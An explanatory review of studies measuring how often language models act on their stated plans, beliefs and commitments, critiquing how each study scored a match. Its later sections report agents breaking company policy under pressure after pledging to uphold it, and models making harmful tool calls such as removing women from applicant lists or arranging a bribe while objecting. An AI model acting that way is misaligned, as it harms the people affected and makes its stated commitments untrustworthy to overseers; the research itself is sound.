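The model playing France wrote in a private note that it would be cautious, then attacked. Germany never saw the note, so it can't have been a bluff.

A model's private statements include plans and beliefs. A plan names actions, so a researcher can check whether the model took them. To test a belief, such as "Germany will probably defend Burgundy", the researcher first has to work out which move it calls for. Studies report that private statements match moves from about 12 to 97 percent of the time, but much of that range comes from differences in how researchers scored a match.

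### Commitments in a Civilization diary

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, had language models play Civilization VI, a strategy game in which players build up an empire over 300 turns or more. The models ended each turn with a diary entry, which had to include concrete actions for the next five to ten turns. From 27 of these entries, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted 142 commitments, such as "Found second city". It then judged whether the model had carried out each one within ten turns, giving half credit for partial execution. The researchers repeated the scoring with shorter and longer deadlines:

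| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| All three | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

Claude scored low at ten turns partly because it was slower to act on its commitments. It trailed GPT-5.4 by 15 points at ten turns but by less than 10 at twenty. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 55 commitments from Claude, 68 from GPT-5.4 and only 19 from Gemini, so a single commitment could move Gemini's score by five points. Commitments from the same entry are also linked, since one surprise attack can upset all of them, and the published confidence intervals don't account for this. Andrews and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the models.

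One of the researchers independently labeled 100 of the commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92 of them (kappa = 0.87). The labels therefore seem to be a fairly reliable record of what the models did, but they don't show whether the models should have done it. If an enemy army appears outside a city, a good player stops building a campus and trains soldiers, yet this is scored as a failure. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate poor follow-through from sensible replanning.

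The published logs could help to distinguish replanning from forgetting, because the models wrote a diary entry every turn. If a later entry explains why the model dropped a plan, it probably replanned. If the plan disappears without explanation, the model may have forgotten it. Changed circumstances are a weak explanation for some of the broken commitments. One was "Check victory progress", which takes a single query. The instructions recommended making that query every 20 turns, but the models made it only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats, they didn't make it in the last 20 turns, although it would have shown that the rival was about to win.

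The score can also be too high, because it counts things the model would have done anyway. By turn 50 the three models had almost three cities on average, so a model that wrote an early plan to found a second city would probably do so even if it never reread its diary. We could estimate how often this happens by scoring each entry against the model's actions at the same point in a different game. Only a score above that rate would show that the diary predicts anything specific to its own game.

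### Plans written before a task

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans for whole tasks. Before starting, a model declared one of four planning modes: following a fixed plan, working step by step and revising as it went, dividing the task into subgoals, or drawing up several plans and picking the best. It then wrote a plan. The software passed this plan to an ordinary agent, which alternated between reasoning and single actions and was not forced to follow the plan.

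The tasks were household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), website navigation (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in the declared order, allowing for other actions in between. These are the shares of runs that passed:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
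| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

(The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 percent for three of these benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1.)

The program counts a plan as failed if the agent misses a single step. An agent with an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step, regardless of the others, would complete 41 percent of four-step plans, 26 percent of six-step plans and 13 percent of nine-step plans. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web are similar, at 39 percent for plans of four or five steps, 31 percent for six or seven, and 10 percent for eight to ten. So its decline on longer plans doesn't necessarily mean that it loses track of them.

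The decline on household chores was too steep for this explanation alone. Gemma kept to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps but only 5 percent of those with six or seven. Each step must also have been less likely to succeed in the longer plans. Perhaps the tasks were harder, or the agent discovered things about the house that made the later steps pointless.

Oota and colleagues describe these failures as a gap between the declared mode and its execution, but the program checks the steps of the plan, not the mode. An agent that declares the step-by-step mode is supposed to revise its plan after seeing what happens. If it drops a step while revising, it fails the check even though it followed its declared mode. At least for that mode, a low pass rate therefore doesn't show that agents failed to follow the mode they declared.

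People also found it hard to tell whether an agent had followed its plan. Two annotators judged 100 household runs and agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.35. The program agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. The researchers take this as support for the program, but such low agreement also means that the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Writing a plan improved results only slightly when nothing enforced it. DeepSeek completed 44 percent of the household tasks without a plan, 48 percent with one, and 84 percent when software made it work through subgoals in order. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent comes from a mode that tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt, so part of that gain is due to the extra attempts.

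### Correct calculations and the wrong button

A model can also fail to act on something it has just worked out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard algorithm scores each button by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus that shrinks with each press, then picks the button with the highest score.

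The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them, all in one reply, over 64 games of 50 steps each. In 87 percent of replies, the model's scores ranked the right button first. But it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. It isn't entirely clear whether the last two percentages are shares of all replies or only of the correct ones. If they are shares of all replies, the model acted on its correct calculations about 24 percent of the time.

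Schmied and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. Most of the gap seems to come from the model repeatedly passing over untried buttons, because the two choices differ only while some buttons remain untried. In other tests with ten buttons, the model had tried about 65 percent of them after 50 steps. When the software made it try every button first, it played almost as well as the algorithm, so it could evidently use the payoffs once it had them.

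The model also may not have "known" which button to press. The researchers extracted the scores from its reply and found the highest one themselves, and a model may write down ten correct scores without noting which is highest. The players in Wang's poker study had to state their decision on a separate line before acting, and their actions almost always matched it. Adding such a line to the bandit task would show whether Gemma failed to identify the right button or identified it and pressed another.

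### Which move a belief calls for

To test whether a move fits a belief, researchers usually ask whether it is a best response. This is the action with the highest average payoff if the belief is correct. Suppose France can attack Burgundy or hold, and receives these points:

| | Germany defends | Germany doesn't defend |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | 0 | 6 |
| France holds | 3 | 2 |

If France believes there is a 70 percent chance that Germany will defend, attacking is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points on average and holding is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7, so holding is the best response. If France puts the chance at 40 percent, attacking is worth 3.6 points and holding 2.4, so France should attack. Holding becomes the better move when the chance is above about 57 percent. France should therefore hold whether it believes the chance is 60 or 95 percent, which means a model can have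 quite inaccurate beliefs and still choose correctly.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, three open-weight models played two-action games like this one against opponents with fixed habits. The researchers estimated each model's belief about its opponent both by asking the model and by decoding the belief from its internal activations. A best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Best responses to the stated beliefs showed the same pattern.

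The 95 percent figure makes the models look worse than they were. The comparison used the probabilities a model gave to both actions, so any probability on the worse action counted against it. In our example, a model that held 99 percent of the time when holding was best would still earn slightly less than one that always held. The researchers found a similar shortfall when they looked only at each model's most likely action, so the problem is real, but the size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's gain over random play was 34 percent of what it would have gained by always choosing the better action. If the stakes were similar in every game, choosing the better action about 67 percent of the time would produce this result.

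The results depended heavily on the models' bias toward the letter A. When the best response to the decoded belief was A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, they gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely. A belief whose best response was A would therefore seem to predict the move well, but mainly because of this bias. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced the bias but did not consistently improve payoffs.

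The prompt for a move asked for only a single letter, so most of these models had no chance to work out the best response before answering. Newer models may have less need for that step. GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no gap in games with two actions, but it did show one in games with three.

### Agreement with stated beliefs and its chance level

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) report how often a move would match a model's stated belief by chance. They had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker and Liar's Dice. At each decision, the model first chose an action. Then, in a separate call that did not show the action, it gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding, such as a card.

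The models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent for random choices among the legal actions. On the same scale as kappa, the models were 5 to 24 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The chance level also varies between games, from 50 percent in the simplest poker game to 12 percent in Liar's Dice. An agreement rate of 45 percent would be below chance in that poker game but almost four times chance in Liar's Dice. An average over several games is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the chance levels.

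Some models also made the same choice whatever cards they held. A near-optimal player would vary its action with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of these the model never did. If an action never changes, any agreement with a changing belief is a coincidence. Kingston and colleagues therefore looked separately at combinations in which the model's action usually changed with the situation. In these, Qwen2.5-14B's actions matched its stated beliefs 19 points more often than chance and Mistral-Nemo's 17 points more often, but OLMo-2-13B's matched 4 points less often than chance. The Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B figures rest on only four combinations each.

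The low agreement could partly come from how the questions were worded. The belief question specified an opponent that nobody could exploit, while the action prompt didn't describe the opponent. A model might reasonably choose its action against a weaker opponent and then state its belief about a stronger one. Kingston and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts.

Better agreement might not have improved the models' play, because their stated beliefs were poor. On average, they were further from the correct probabilities for a near-optimal opponent than the beliefs of someone who ignored everything after the deal.

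### Changing what the model has written

The grid-world study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, hid nothing from its agent, gpt-oss-20b, which could see a complete map with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. In three cases the researchers describe, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to go that way.

Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but the study also followed the agent's preferred direction as it reasoned. The preference changed 682 times in the decisions for which the researchers had collected reports about the map. At least one of the six tracked reports became correct or incorrect in only 14 of those changes, so a reader could rarely have predicted a change of direction from a corrected mistake. However, the reports slightly improved forecasts of when the agent would abandon a good direction for a bad one.

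The same researchers tested whether text in the agent's reasoning can cause its move. They stopped the agent partway through its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, and made it pick a direction immediately. The added sentence always switched the agent's choice when the agent had been giving a probability below 0.7 to the direction it would otherwise have taken. Even when that probability was 0.95 or above, the sentence switched the choice 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

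This is good evidence that what a model has written can affect what it does next. A private note like France's would probably have a weaker effect, because the added sentence named the action and came just before the forced choice. A word like "cautious" leaves many moves open, and a model normally has time to reconsider. Researchers could still test postures the same way, by replacing "hold" with "advance" in a model's own reply before it writes its orders.

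### Commitments that never vary

Outside games, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a workplace agent behaves the same after its operator replaces the underlying model. The researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. They then gave it a specific case with several options and pushed back on its choice. Another model rated the initial commitment from 1 to 5 and judged the final choice.

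In all 5,760 runs, the commitment scored at least 4 (strong). With the standard persona and memory, the agent then broke the policy in 2.9 percent of runs with Gemma4-31B, 5.5 percent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.2 percent with GLM-5.3-Flash. The final choice therefore matched the commitment at least 93.8 percent of the time, the highest rate among these studies.

However, a commitment that is strong in every run can't predict which runs will end in a violation. Kang and colleagues note that the gap they measured between words and actions is just the violation rate. Without the persona and memory, Gemma still expressed a strong commitment in every run, but it broke the policy in 8.8 percent of them, about three times as often as with the persona and memory.

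The commitments did vary a little above the cutoff. The average score was 4.98 for Gemma, 4.94 for DeepSeek and 4.90 for GLM, and Gemma had the fewest violations and GLM the most. The two rankings would match by chance one time in six, so the match may mean nothing. An average of 4.90 implies that about one GLM run in ten scored a 4 rather than a 5. Comparing violation rates between the GLM runs that scored 4 and those that scored 5 would test, though weakly, whether the strength of a commitment matters. A more specific question about the coming case might also produce more varied answers, but the researchers didn't try one.

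### Refusals that come with harmful actions

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to do something clearly unethical at work, such as removing women from a list of job applicants. The models could use 21 ordinary office tools. Across 194,400 trials, they made 16,822 substantive tool calls, meaning calls that did more than read a database and included at least one meaningful argument. In 8.57 percent of those cases, a judge model found both a harmful call and a refusal or objection. In one case, Qwen3-14B tried to arrange a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

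The 8.57 percent figure leaves out every refusal without a tool call, so it is not the share of all refusals that models went back on. It represents about 1,440 cases, while more than 177,000 trials contained no substantive tool call. If most of those trials ended in a refusal, only about 1 percent of all refusals came with a harmful action.

The choice of denominator also distorts comparisons between models. Llama-4-Scout's rate was 50 percent and Qwen3-14B's was 4 percent, but the two models had similar numbers of such cases, 137 and 124, in the same number of trials. Scout's rate was higher because it made only 272 substantive calls, compared with 3,036 for Qwen3-14B.

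The judge read the model's final message, which the model wrote after using the tools. That is too late for anyone to use the message to prevent harm, and the rate doesn't measure whether a refusal predicts what a model will do next. Also, a model that writes "this is illegal" and does it anyway has objected but not refused, so it has behaved badly without contradicting itself.

The exact rate is uncertain. One of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases and found that only two thirds of the judge's labels for this category were correct. Adjusting for such errors gives an estimate of 12.9 percent, with an interval from 4.9 to 24.1 percent. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the tool calls in a simulated company, 69 percent of those in this category changed the company's records or settings.

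### Immediate decisions and long plans

| Study | What the model stated | Time to act | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | Concrete commitments | 10 turns | Commitments carried out, with half credit for part | 48–66% |
| Oota and colleagues | A list of steps | The whole task | Runs with every step in order | 12–68% |
| Schmied and colleagues | A score for each button | Same reply | Presses of the right button after correct scores | 21–24% |
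| Kingston and colleagues | Probabilities for hidden information | Same decision, separate call | Best responses | 39–53% (36–38% by chance) |
| Kang and colleagues | Strong commitment to policy | Next two replies | Final choices that complied | 94–97% |
| Bonás and colleagues | Refusal or objection | None, since it came after the action | Substantive calls that were harmful despite it | 8.6% (a mismatch rate) |

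Whether a model does what it said it would seems to depend more on how much work remains between the statement and the move than on how much time passes. If models mainly lost track of their intentions over time, they would match their immediate decisions more closely than their long plans, and the table doesn't show that pattern. One of the lowest rates of agreement comes from a bandit player that made its choice in the same reply as its calculation, but still had to find the highest score and press an unfamiliar button. Wang's poker models also acted at once, but they had already named the action, and they almost always matched their stated decisions.

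Length can also raise or lower the rate at which models follow through, depending on the scoring. A later deadline raised the Civilization scores because the models had more chances to do what they had promised. In the study by Oota and colleagues, longer plans lowered the scores because the agent had more chances to miss a step. In some of their runs, software enforced a fixed plan. DeepSeek completed 87 percent of its steps on household tasks in those runs but only 59 percent of its plans in full, a 28-point difference that comes entirely from the measure.

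Kingston and colleagues mention an experiment with the party game Werewolf in which agents acted on their beliefs only about 21 percent of the time, but they warn against comparing that figure with their own. The Werewolf researchers gave each agent a belief and required its action to match the top-ranked target exactly. Kingston and colleagues asked each agent for its own belief and accepted any action that tied for best, which is a much easier standard to meet.

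Differences between models are easier to trust when researchers scored them the same way, but the models may still have set themselves different tasks. In the study by Oota and colleagues, Gemma had the lowest overall rate of keeping to its plans on household chores, partly because it wrote longer plans, with an average of 7.6 steps against DeepSeek's 6.2. Among plans with four or five steps, Gemma kept to 50 percent and DeepSeek to 37 percent. On software repairs, DeepSeek's overall rate was about twice Gemma's. Plan length doesn't explain that difference, because DeepSeek's rate was still about twice as high among plans with four or five steps.
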